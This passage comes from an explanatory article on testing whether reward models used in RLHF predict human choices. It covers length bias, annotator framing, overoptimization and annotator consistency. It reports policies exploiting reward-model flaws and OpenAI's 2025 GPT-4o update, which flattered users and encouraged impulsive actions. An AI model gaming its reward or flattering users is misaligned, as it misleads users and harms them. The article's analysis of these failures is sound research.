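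For a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent pieces and had the model write longer versions of the weaker ones. For example, if the excellent piece had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. The excellent piece won 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original comparisons.

A reward model fitted to the original choices predicts that the excellent piece will still win 70.3% of the time if it attributes those choices entirely to quality, and 29.7% if it attributes them entirely to length. The result lies between the two. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it. The 95% interval for the remaining advantage is 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points, so the data clearly reject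 the quality-only model and only narrowly reject the length-only model.

They don't conclude that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal analysis may cover more cases, and rewriting the weaker pieces from scratch may have improved them. In the original data, a larger gap in length also did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer piece, which weakly suggests that they weren't judging by length alone.

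A developer who cannot pay for new judgments can hold out a whole dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others. They trained a small reward model on the original labels, then used it to label data for a larger one. When they applied their own training method to HelpSteer3, the larger model beat the smaller by 0.3 percentage points on new HelpSteer3 pairs and by 4.7 on UltraFeedback, but did 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Such a failure is hard to diagnose because the prompts, answers, annotators and instructions changed at once.

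| Study | What changes | What the reward model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | One attribute of the answer | Nothing; only its response is measured |
| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Attributes that should or should not matter | An assumption |
| *reWordBench* | Wording | An assumption |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Wording, added warnings or praise | An assumption |
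| *DynaCF* | Formatting, wordiness, tone | An assumption |
| *RM-Bench* | Style and correctness | The correct answer |
| *RMGAP* | The preference stated in the prompt | The answer built to suit it |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Five features, one at a time | People's choices |
| Le and colleagues | The whole dataset | Recorded labels, some from AI |

### Changing the question instead of the answers

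A holdout can also keep the options fixed and change how annotators judge them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could make people's choices fit a chosen model better. Participants played a simple delivery game, learned what each event was worth, and then compared short stretches of driving. The study used two models from Knox and colleagues' earlier work. In one, people prefer the path with the higher total, and in the other, they prefer the path with less regret.

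The researchers tested three interventions. The first displayed each path's total reward or its regret, without telling people to use it. This was a proof of concept, since calculating either figure requires already knowing the reward. The second taught people to work out one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

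One follow-up trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space game with different rewards. The other added tunnels that led to random places, so that a good decision could turn out badly. This made it possible to distinguish regret from a third rule, under which people judge a path by the points earned so far plus the prospects from where it ends.

The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly when applied without any randomness.

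| Intervention | Rule it encouraged | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Total | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Total | 54.8% | 65.2% |
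| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, random tunnels | Points plus prospects | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, and so did training them. Training people to use regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because it tired them. They reported more trouble focusing than people trained to use totals. The new question clearly helped only the rule based on totals. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage the third rule instead made choices fit regret significantly better, as measured by the loss used in fitting.

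There is reason for some caution about the smaller effects, because outside the first experiment each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their several hundred choices as independent.

People can follow a rule without agreeing with it. Those trained to choose by total points rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. Their choices fitted the rule well because the researchers had taught it to them and then asked which path had the highest score so far.

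A better fit did not guarantee a better reward function either. After training on totals, the choices matched the rule, but the rewards fitted to them often produced poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected the cause was the ambiguity described earlier about a constant added to every step's reward. The fitted rewards improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early and the other didn't. In the space game, training on regret led to better fitted rewards even though it did not improve the fit.

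So a specification test that favours one rule over another does so only for the question, screen and instructions used in the test. The choice of rule matters less for most language models, because total reward and regret largely coincide when the task is to judge a single answer, though they could differ for long conversations. The wording of the question could matter in either case. A reward model fitted to answers to "Which is more helpful?" may not predict answers to "Which would you rather read?"

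### Wrong reward or changed context?

When the padding prediction fails, the cause may be the reward model, the edited answers or the conditions in which people judged them. The developer can partly separate these causes.

The group that compares the original answers checks the annotators. In the invented example, this group split 50/50, as predicted, so the prediction failed only for the padded answers. If it had also failed for the original answers, the annotators or their instructions would be the more likely cause. Yang and colleagues had no such check, since the returning lawyers judged only changed pairs, in a later session. To check the edits, the developer can have other people look for errors or lost content in the padded answers, because a clumsy rewrite would also lower those answers' win rate.

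If neither check finds a problem, the developer can add the held-out comparisons to the data and refit the reward model. If one set of rewards fits both the old and the new choices, the old rewards were wrong or the old data could not determine them, and more varied data will fix the problem. In the example, the refitted model's value for padding would be about 0.04 instead of 0.49, and its other predictions might stay the same.

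When the same answers to the same prompt get different verdicts, the difference comes from the context. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer the padded answer when they have 30 seconds, and 45% prefer it when they have five minutes. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs, so it has to predict the same share both times, however much data it is fitted to. A drop from 62% to 55% could just mean that people chose less consistently, but if everyone shares the same rewards, inconsistency alone can't push the share below 50%.

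In the delivery game, the researchers taught everyone what each event was worth, so they could attribute the changed choices to how people applied those values. Nobody can teach annotators the true worth of a poem, so if a new question changes which poem they prefer, it may have changed what they value or only what they reported. The developer can add the question, or the time allowed, to the reward model's inputs and predict both sets of choices, but still has to decide which setting to assume when training the policy.

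## Does training on a reward model deliver the improvement it predicts?

A test on edited answers covers only the changes the developer thought of, and training may produce others. The most direct check is to train a policy on the reward model, ask people how much better it is, and compare their answers with the improvement the reward model predicted.

Economists can rarely test whether a model delivers the improvement it predicts, because a government or company has to act on it first. Misra and Nair, in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, had that opportunity with an American maker of contact lenses. They had three years of data on 87 salespeople, whose pay depended on quotas. Someone too far below the quota, or too close to the ceiling on sales that counted toward pay, had little reason to work harder. A good quarter could also raise the next quota.

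The researchers estimated each salesperson's preferences separately, looking for values under which the person's actual pattern of effort left that person better off than hundreds of slight variations would have. They then simulated sales under other contracts and found that dropping the quotas would raise profit. The company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). Chicago Booth adds that the company made some changes to the researchers' proposal.

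Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year, and Misra and Nair report that the salespeople's behaviour and output changed as predicted. The match with the prediction is better evidence for the model than the extra revenue, since a wrong model can recommend a good contract by luck. The 9% seems to come from a comparison over time, so other changes could have affected it. Misra and Nair consider the figure conservative because of the recession in 2009 and 2010. A later study, *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management*, also tested its model in the field by comparing counterfactual with actual outcomes.

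### Turning reward gaps into a predicted win rate

For an AI system, the developer gives the same new prompts to the starting policy and the trained policy. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in reward between each pair of answers into the probability that a person will prefer the trained policy's answer. The average of these probabilities is the predicted win rate. People then compare the answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which.

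The predicted win rate is the average of the chances on each prompt, not the chance at the average gap. Suppose the gap is 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average gap is 1, which would give a win rate of 73%. But the chances are 95% and 27%, so the reward model predicts 61%.

In an invented example, the reward model predicts a win rate of 70%, but the trained policy wins 58% of 1,000 votes cast by people. Two equally good policies would each win 50%, so the predicted gain is 20 percentage points and the measured gain is 8, or 40% of the prediction. With a standard error of about 1.6 points on the win rate, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, so training has improved the policy, but by much less than predicted.

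To find out why, the developer can also collect votes on pairs of answers from the starting policy for which the reward model predicts 70%. If the higher-scoring answer wins only 58% of these votes too, the reward model is overconfident in general, or the voters choose less consistently than the annotators did. Shrinking every reward gap by the same factor would then correct the prediction. If the higher-scoring answer wins 70%, the reward model is accurate on the starting policy's answers, and training has produced answers that the model overrates. Shrinking every gap would then make the accurate predictions wrong.

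### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Evan Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran this experiment for Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the project presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena users, and 1,000 came from knowledge and maths tests. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and a randomly picked answer became the "rejected" one. The team then trained a policy on these pairs with DPO.

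For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified models. They cast 12,190 votes without seeing the models' names. A Bradley–Terry model turned the votes into scores, on a scale where a model 400 points ahead of another is expected to beat it ten times for every loss. The starting model scored 1178.

| Reward model | Trained policy's score | Implied win rate against the starting model |
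|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 54% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 52% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 49% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 49% |

Four policies were clearly better than the starting model. Another four scored slightly below it, but their 95% intervals overlap its own, so training may have made no difference. The best policy closed about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and the unmodified Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large and scored 1228.

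The paper doesn't give the win rates that the reward models would have predicted, so we can't calculate how much of each predicted gain training delivered. For the bottom four reward models, the votes are consistent with a gain of at most one or two percentage points, so any of them that predicted a win rate of 60% was wrong.

### Which cheap measures predicted the votes?

The team compared the outcome with dozens of measures that need no training. Accuracy on individual human preferences did best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Among tests with checkable answers, maths was the most informative.

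A reward model's ability to rank language models predicted almost nothing about how well a policy trained on it would do. On PPE's hard prompts, Skywork Gemma 27B ranked 20 language models almost as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with only 57% of individual votes, and the policy trained on it was no better than the starting model. Errors in scoring single answers can average out when a reward model ranks language models over hundreds of prompts, but in training the policy learns from the scores of single answers.

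Nine reward models are enough to show that the choice of reward model matters, because the best and worst policies differ by 44 points, far more than the uncertainty in the votes. A bigger reward model isn't necessarily better, since the policy trained on the largest one came last.

Nine reward models are too few to establish how well accuracy predicts the result of training. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team's charts also show more than 70 combinations of measure and topic, and some of those would correlate well by chance. Several of the paper's authors had built the two Athene models, which came top in both accuracy and votes. On the hard prompts, the correlation in the published scores is 0.71 across all nine reward models, but only 0.28 without those two.

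The team trained only one policy per reward model, so the intervals for the policies' scores reflect the limited number of votes but not the variation between training runs. According to the paper, the results apply only to one starting model and one algorithm.

### Why the predicted gain shrinks as training goes on

A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Choosing the highest-scoring answers favours both high quality and positive errors. The scores of the chosen answers therefore tend to overstate their quality, even if the errors average zero over all answers.

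How far the improvement falls short of the reward model's prediction depends on the kind of error in its scores. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the selected answer's lead over the mean score then reflects higher quality, whether we pick the best of 16 answers or the best of 1,000. Picking from more answers still improves quality, and the developer only has to halve the predicted improvement.

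Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers correctly, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −5 but gets a score of 10 because of a flaw in the reward model.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that one exploits the flaw | Average score of the selected answer | Average quality |
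|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The prediction is nearly right when the reward model selects from 16 answers, so a developer who tested it only with that many would find little wrong with it. When it selects from 1,000, the score has quadrupled, but the selected answer is worse than a random one.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Because human votes at every stage would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised policies against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward roughly followed

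best-of-N sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors erode that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N sampling reaches its highest true reward at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. That is half of what it would be if the initial rate of improvement had continued. At d = 5 the gain is zero.

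Larger reward models and more comparison data delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. The curves describe one experimental setup in which a reward model served as the judge, so a developer can't use the fitted numbers to decide when to stop another training run.

Later work has found overoptimisation using more direct measures of quality. PPE includes programming problems whose answers can be checked with tests. As the number of candidate programs rose towards 32, many reward models began to pick a correct one less often. A good overall result can also hide a serious weakness in one area: InternLM2 7B preferred the correct program to an incorrect one in only 44% of pairs, yet the policy trained on it came third in the human vote.

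The collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B, described earlier, is a more recent example. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, uses overoptimisation to explore ways of evaluating reward models. Gans (2026) analyses the problem theoretically in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. In his model, RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and the reward matches true quality, but can amplify the error when the reward doesn't match.

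A developer can look for the turning point by saving the policy at several stages of training and collecting votes on each version. Suppose the predicted win rates against the starting policy are 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%, and the observed ones are 56%, 58%, 57% and 48%. Measured from a 50% win rate, the observed gain is 60% of the predicted gain for the first version, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, and the fourth version is no better than the starting policy. The developer can treat the falling share as a warning while the policy is still better than it was at the start.

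### A flattering update that users seemed to like

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, making the model noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

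Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the test results and the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

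So a policy experiment can go well and still miss a serious fault. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial measured largely whether users were pleased, so both could miss the same faults. Even if users' choices are the right standard, an average can hide failures on a small share of prompts. Suppose an update wins 55% of votes on most prompts but only 20% on the 2% of prompts where someone is in distress. Its overall win rate is still about 54%. To notice the failure, a developer would have to collect enough votes on those prompts and analyze them separately.

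### Checking whether the score still means the same thing

A full experiment for every candidate policy is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a cheaper procedure for evaluations in which a language model scores the answers. They collect a small number of expensive judgments on the starting policy's answers and fit a curve that converts the language model's score into the expensive one. The curve can also account for the answer's length, because judges often favour long answers.

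The curve may stop being accurate when the policy changes, even if the prompts stay the same. For example, a score of 8 might correspond to good answers from one policy and to long-winded ones from another. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect perhaps 50 to 200 expensive judgments on each new policy and calculate

average of (expensive judgment − judgment predicted from the cheap score)

This average equals the error in the new policy's estimated value, apart from sampling error. If the average differs significantly from zero, they refit the curve or decline to report a value.

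The same check works for a reward model. In the invented example with a predicted win rate of 70%, each vote counts as 1 if the trained policy wins and 0 if it loses. The votes average 0.58, so the average error is 0.58 − 0.70, or −0.12. With 100 votes the standard error is about 0.05, so even that small sample would probably show that the prediction was too high, though it would not measure the policy's improvement precisely.

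Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies: a language model, a copy run with a different random seed, a larger model, the original with different instructions, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the judgments and a model about 16 times cheaper supplied the scores, so the study shows agreement with GPT-5, not with people.

The calibrated scores ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the raw scores. When GPT-5 judged only 5% of the answers, the accuracy was 99% at a fourteenth of the cost of judging them all. Calibration made more difference to the estimated values than to the rankings. The 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve did so about 95% of the time.

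The copy, the larger model and the version with different instructions all passed the check. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average error of −0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

Developers train policies to score well with a reward model, but none of the five policies had been trained to score well with the judge. Such training could make the curve fail in less obvious ways than an instruction to be unhelpful does. A policy can also pass the test when the reward model overrates its poems and underrates its code by the same amount, because the errors cancel in the average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error separately within ten bands of the predicted score, which could catch some of these cases.

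### Reusing judgments of another policy

Off-policy evaluation would be cheaper still, because it evaluates a new policy using only reactions to the old policy's answers. Suppose the old policy gave a short answer 80% of the time and a detailed one 20%, and the new policy reverses these shares. Users liked 50% of the short answers and 75% of the detailed ones. We weight each recorded reaction by the new policy's share of that type of answer divided by the old policy's share, which is 0.25 for short answers and 4 for detailed ones. The weighted average gives an estimate that users would like 70% of the new policy's answers.

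Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt this method to human rankings of several answers. They estimate how often the answer a policy ranks first is also the one that people prefer from its list, which isn't the same as its win rate against another policy. They compare three approaches:

- The direct method fits a reward model to the old rankings and uses it to predict people's reactions to the new policy. It can be badly wrong if the reward model is, so it can't serve as an independent test of that model.
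- The weighting method makes no assumption about rewards. It needs the correct probability of each answer under both policies, and the old policy must sometimes have given the answers that the new one gives.
- The doubly robust method adds a weighted correction to the direct method. It is unbiased if either the reward model or the probabilities are correct.

In simulations with seven possible answers to each prompt and a correctly specified reward model, a version of the doubly robust method did best.

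Language models can give far more than seven answers. If the new policy is 10% more likely to produce each of the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, that answer gets a weight of about 14,000, so a few recorded reactions can determine the whole estimate.

Landesberg and Narayan found that weighting failed on their five policies. For all but the copy, the weights were so uneven that the recorded answers were only as informative as an equally weighted sample less than 1% of the size. Smoothing the weights raised this figure above 80%, but the method still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The old policy had rarely given the kinds of answer typical of the new ones, and smoothing can't supply reactions to answers that nobody saw. The recorded probabilities were also unreliable, since even the copy's weights were far from equal.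 Having the new policy write fresh answers and scoring them with the calibrated judge worked much better.

### Combining a simulator with a small experiment

Records of ordinary use have another problem, because users choose which model to ask. If programmers take their hardest bugs to model B, B may get worse ratings than model A even if B is better at programming.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a randomised experiment and a simulator are together enough to remove this bias. The experiment assigns models to users at random and records their ratings. The simulator simply runs each model again on saved prompts. For a model a and a prompt x,

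value of a on x = average, over answers m that a gives to x, of r(x, m)

where r(x, m) is the average rating of answer m to prompt x in the experiment. The records of ordinary use can make the estimates more precise, but the proof doesn't need them.

The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces the answers users would have received, and that those answers are of kinds the experiment covered. It also assumes that a person would rate the same answer the same way in the experiment and in ordinary use. Given the prompt and the model, the answer must not depend on anything hidden about the user, which rules out long conversations where the user's reactions shape what comes next. To calculate an overall average, the experiment also needs the same mix of prompts as ordinary use.

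Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating r, using summaries of news articles by 20 models. They measured how much quality users would lose by following each method's recommendations instead of using the best model for each article. With 2,000 ordinary records and 20 randomised ratings, the loss was 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1 when r was estimated from the randomised ratings alone, and 0.0128 when a method pooled them with the ordinary records. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone did slightly better than pooling, with a loss of 0.0121 against 0.0128.

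No method was best in every case. On programming tasks, the ranking of methods changed with how much the reward depended on fixing the bug rather than on features such as the size of the code change. The researchers created both the "ordinary" records and the "experiments" by resampling stored answers, and they advise confirming any decision with a live randomised evaluation.

For a newly trained policy, coverage is the hardest assumption to meet. The theorem applies only to models that took part in the experiment, and a policy that has just learned to exploit a reward model may give answers unlike any that people have rated. The developer can save money by replaying the policy on many prompts, but must still include some of its answers in the experiment.

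## Can any of these tests separate intended preferences from recorded choices?

All the tests so far compare a reward model with what people chose. Suppose annotators prefer confident answers because they mistake confidence for accuracy. A reward model that learned this mistake perfectly would predict held-out choices, satisfy the overidentifying restrictions, and correctly forecast what people choose when answers become more confident. A policy trained on it would win the predicted share of votes, because the voters make the same mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users and which trial users seemed to like, suggests that this kind of problem can occur in practice.

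### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a mistake

Suppose a developer has already separated accuracy from tone with well-designed comparisons. When two answers have the same tone, 88% of annotators prefer the accurate one. When they are equally accurate, 95% prefer the confident one. In a Bradley–Terry model, accuracy is then worth 2 points and confidence 3, so a confident, wrong answer beats a hesitant, accurate one 73% of the time. At least four accounts of what annotators want fit all these shares:

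| What annotators want | How they choose | True value of accuracy | True value of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence | They usually pick what they want | 2 | 3 |
| Only accuracy | A confident tone misleads them by 3 points | 2 | 0 |
| Inaccuracy and hesitancy | They usually pick what they don't want | −2 | −3 |
| Nothing in particular | They follow habit | 0 | 0 |

A developer who accepts the first account will train a policy to sound confident even when it is wrong. If the second account is correct, that policy would disappoint the annotators who chose its answers.

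*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. In the paper, a planner is the rule that turns a person's rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output what the person does.

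Observing people in a second environment can remove some of the ambiguity about their rewards when they choose without error, but not when they may make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the reward is still undetermined. Caution doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever an AI system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

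A preference for simple accounts tends to favour those in which people never make mistakes, though Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and offer mostly qualitative arguments for it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The first account is simple because it treats every choice as a desire. The third adds only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The second has to specify how far tone misleads people, and real biases need much more detail than that. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

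The recorded choices don't rule out the third account. We reject it because we already have beliefs about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A developer who wants to correct annotators' mistakes also needs such assumptions, and has to defend them with something other than the recorded choices.

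### When a response is not a preference

Presumably, someone with a real preference should give the same answer when asked twice. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated political questions months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person answers without having an opinion. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

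Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should look for both problems before they decide how to combine annotators' judgments. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from people who rated the same answer more than once on PRISM's 100-point scale:

- A non-attitude contains no information about values, so developers should drop it or give it less weight. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
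- A constructed preference contains some information but depends on what the person happened to consider. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a lapse in attention. One person gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question.
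- A genuine preference reflects the person's values, though it may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to an answer that agreed with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in PRISM and PluriHarms. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts, many of them borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri's team found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

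Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the two answers were not identical in about half of the 136 PRISM cases. The rate was 55% in a robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs, but that check seems to match only the prompts, and people have good reason to score different answers differently.

The clearest cases are the 44 in which the prompt, answer and language model were the same. The researchers classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages don't apply to annotations in general, because the team selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content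 as non-attitudes, although a careless click would look the same.

PluriHarms examines seven pairs of prompts. It classifies three pairs as the same request in different words, yet 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, but 8% of the time people rated it more than 15 points less harmful.

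One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, one prompt includes the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other includes a request for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably consider the second more harmful.

### What happens without the inconsistent annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points.

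Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, the team divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

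The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators, with 50 as the cut-off for harm. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure probably combines them.

The ratio may also penalise careful annotators, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates five privacy prompts at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 may be distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, but will look less consistent than someone who rates all five at 80 because they mention privacy, provided the second person's ratings vary between themes. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that the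 excluded people lacked real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### What consistency checks miss

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks:

- A temporal check repeats the same item later.
- A framing check rewords the item without changing its meaning.
- An order check swaps the positions of the two answers.
- A cross-item check compares a person's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

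The simplest version is cheap. If 10,000 annotations cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Someone who chooses differently when a comparison is repeated may still have had a preference, because sincere judgments also vary when the preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), real users compared answers to their own questions. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. We would expect that rate if each person had an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite each time. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, although the sample is too small to establish that difference.

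Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference of this kind can be worth learning. But they are concerned that a random utility model treats it the same way as a non-attitude or a choice that depends on wording the reward model should ignore.

Answers can also pass these checks without meaning what the developer thinks they mean. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, and each can apply that meaning consistently for years. Fitting a separate reward model to each person will then preserve a misunderstanding that clearer instructions might have removed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences by interviewing annotators and testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether people from different groups respond differently to an item even though they are alike on the quality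 it is supposed to measure.

Consistent mistakes pass the four checks too. An annotator who always trusts a confident tone will still trust it next week, when the answers are swapped, and when the prompt is reworded.

### Which choices should count when they conflict?

Welfare economists have a related problem, because they usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule for people whose choices conflict. Option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any conditions. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them.

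For example, a shopper might choose strawberry jam over any single alternative but buy nothing when facing thirty flavours. The rule then doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing for that shopper. Similarly, if an annotator prefers A to B whichever is shown first and under any time limit, but prefers B to C only when rushed, the rule ranks A above B but doesn't rank B against C. Annotators sometimes make mistakes, so a developer would probably have to replace "never" in the rule with "rarely".

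The rule can't produce a cycle as long as people also choose among all the options at once. If x beat y, y beat z, and z beat x, someone offered all three could choose none of them, because each would be beaten by another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that when conflicts between choices are small, their rule gives nearly the same result as ordinary welfare analysis. A developer who finds only minor effects of order and wording could keep using the usual reward model without much worry about those effects.

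Preferences can differ between conditions without conflicting. Someone may want a short answer on a phone and a long one at a desk, and both are real preferences. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would still matter if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. The small screen would still matter if the developer picked the answer, so the reward model should take it into account. The order in which an annotator saw the answers would no longer matter. Similarly, the model has reason to favor a shorter answer when the user is in a hurry, but not when only the annotator was. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may disagree about which conditions matter in this sense.

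Their rule never overrules a choice a person makes consistently. If a confident tone misleads annotators under every condition, the rule will favour confident answers. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. They cite American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors don't want to be hit by a car, and an analyst needs only evidence about where they looked to discount the choice. A developer could similarly discount a comparison if a short quiz showed that the annotator had missed a false statement in one answer.

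Asking people which of their choices they stand by may not reveal their intended preferences, because their answer is another choice and may depend on the conditions in the same way. If their answers differ between conditions, asking them to choose between those answers repeats the problem.

### Standards from outside the comparison data

Based on these ideas, a developer could use several kinds of evidence as an outside standard. Each can expose some mistakes, but using it requires an assumption about which judgments deserve more trust.

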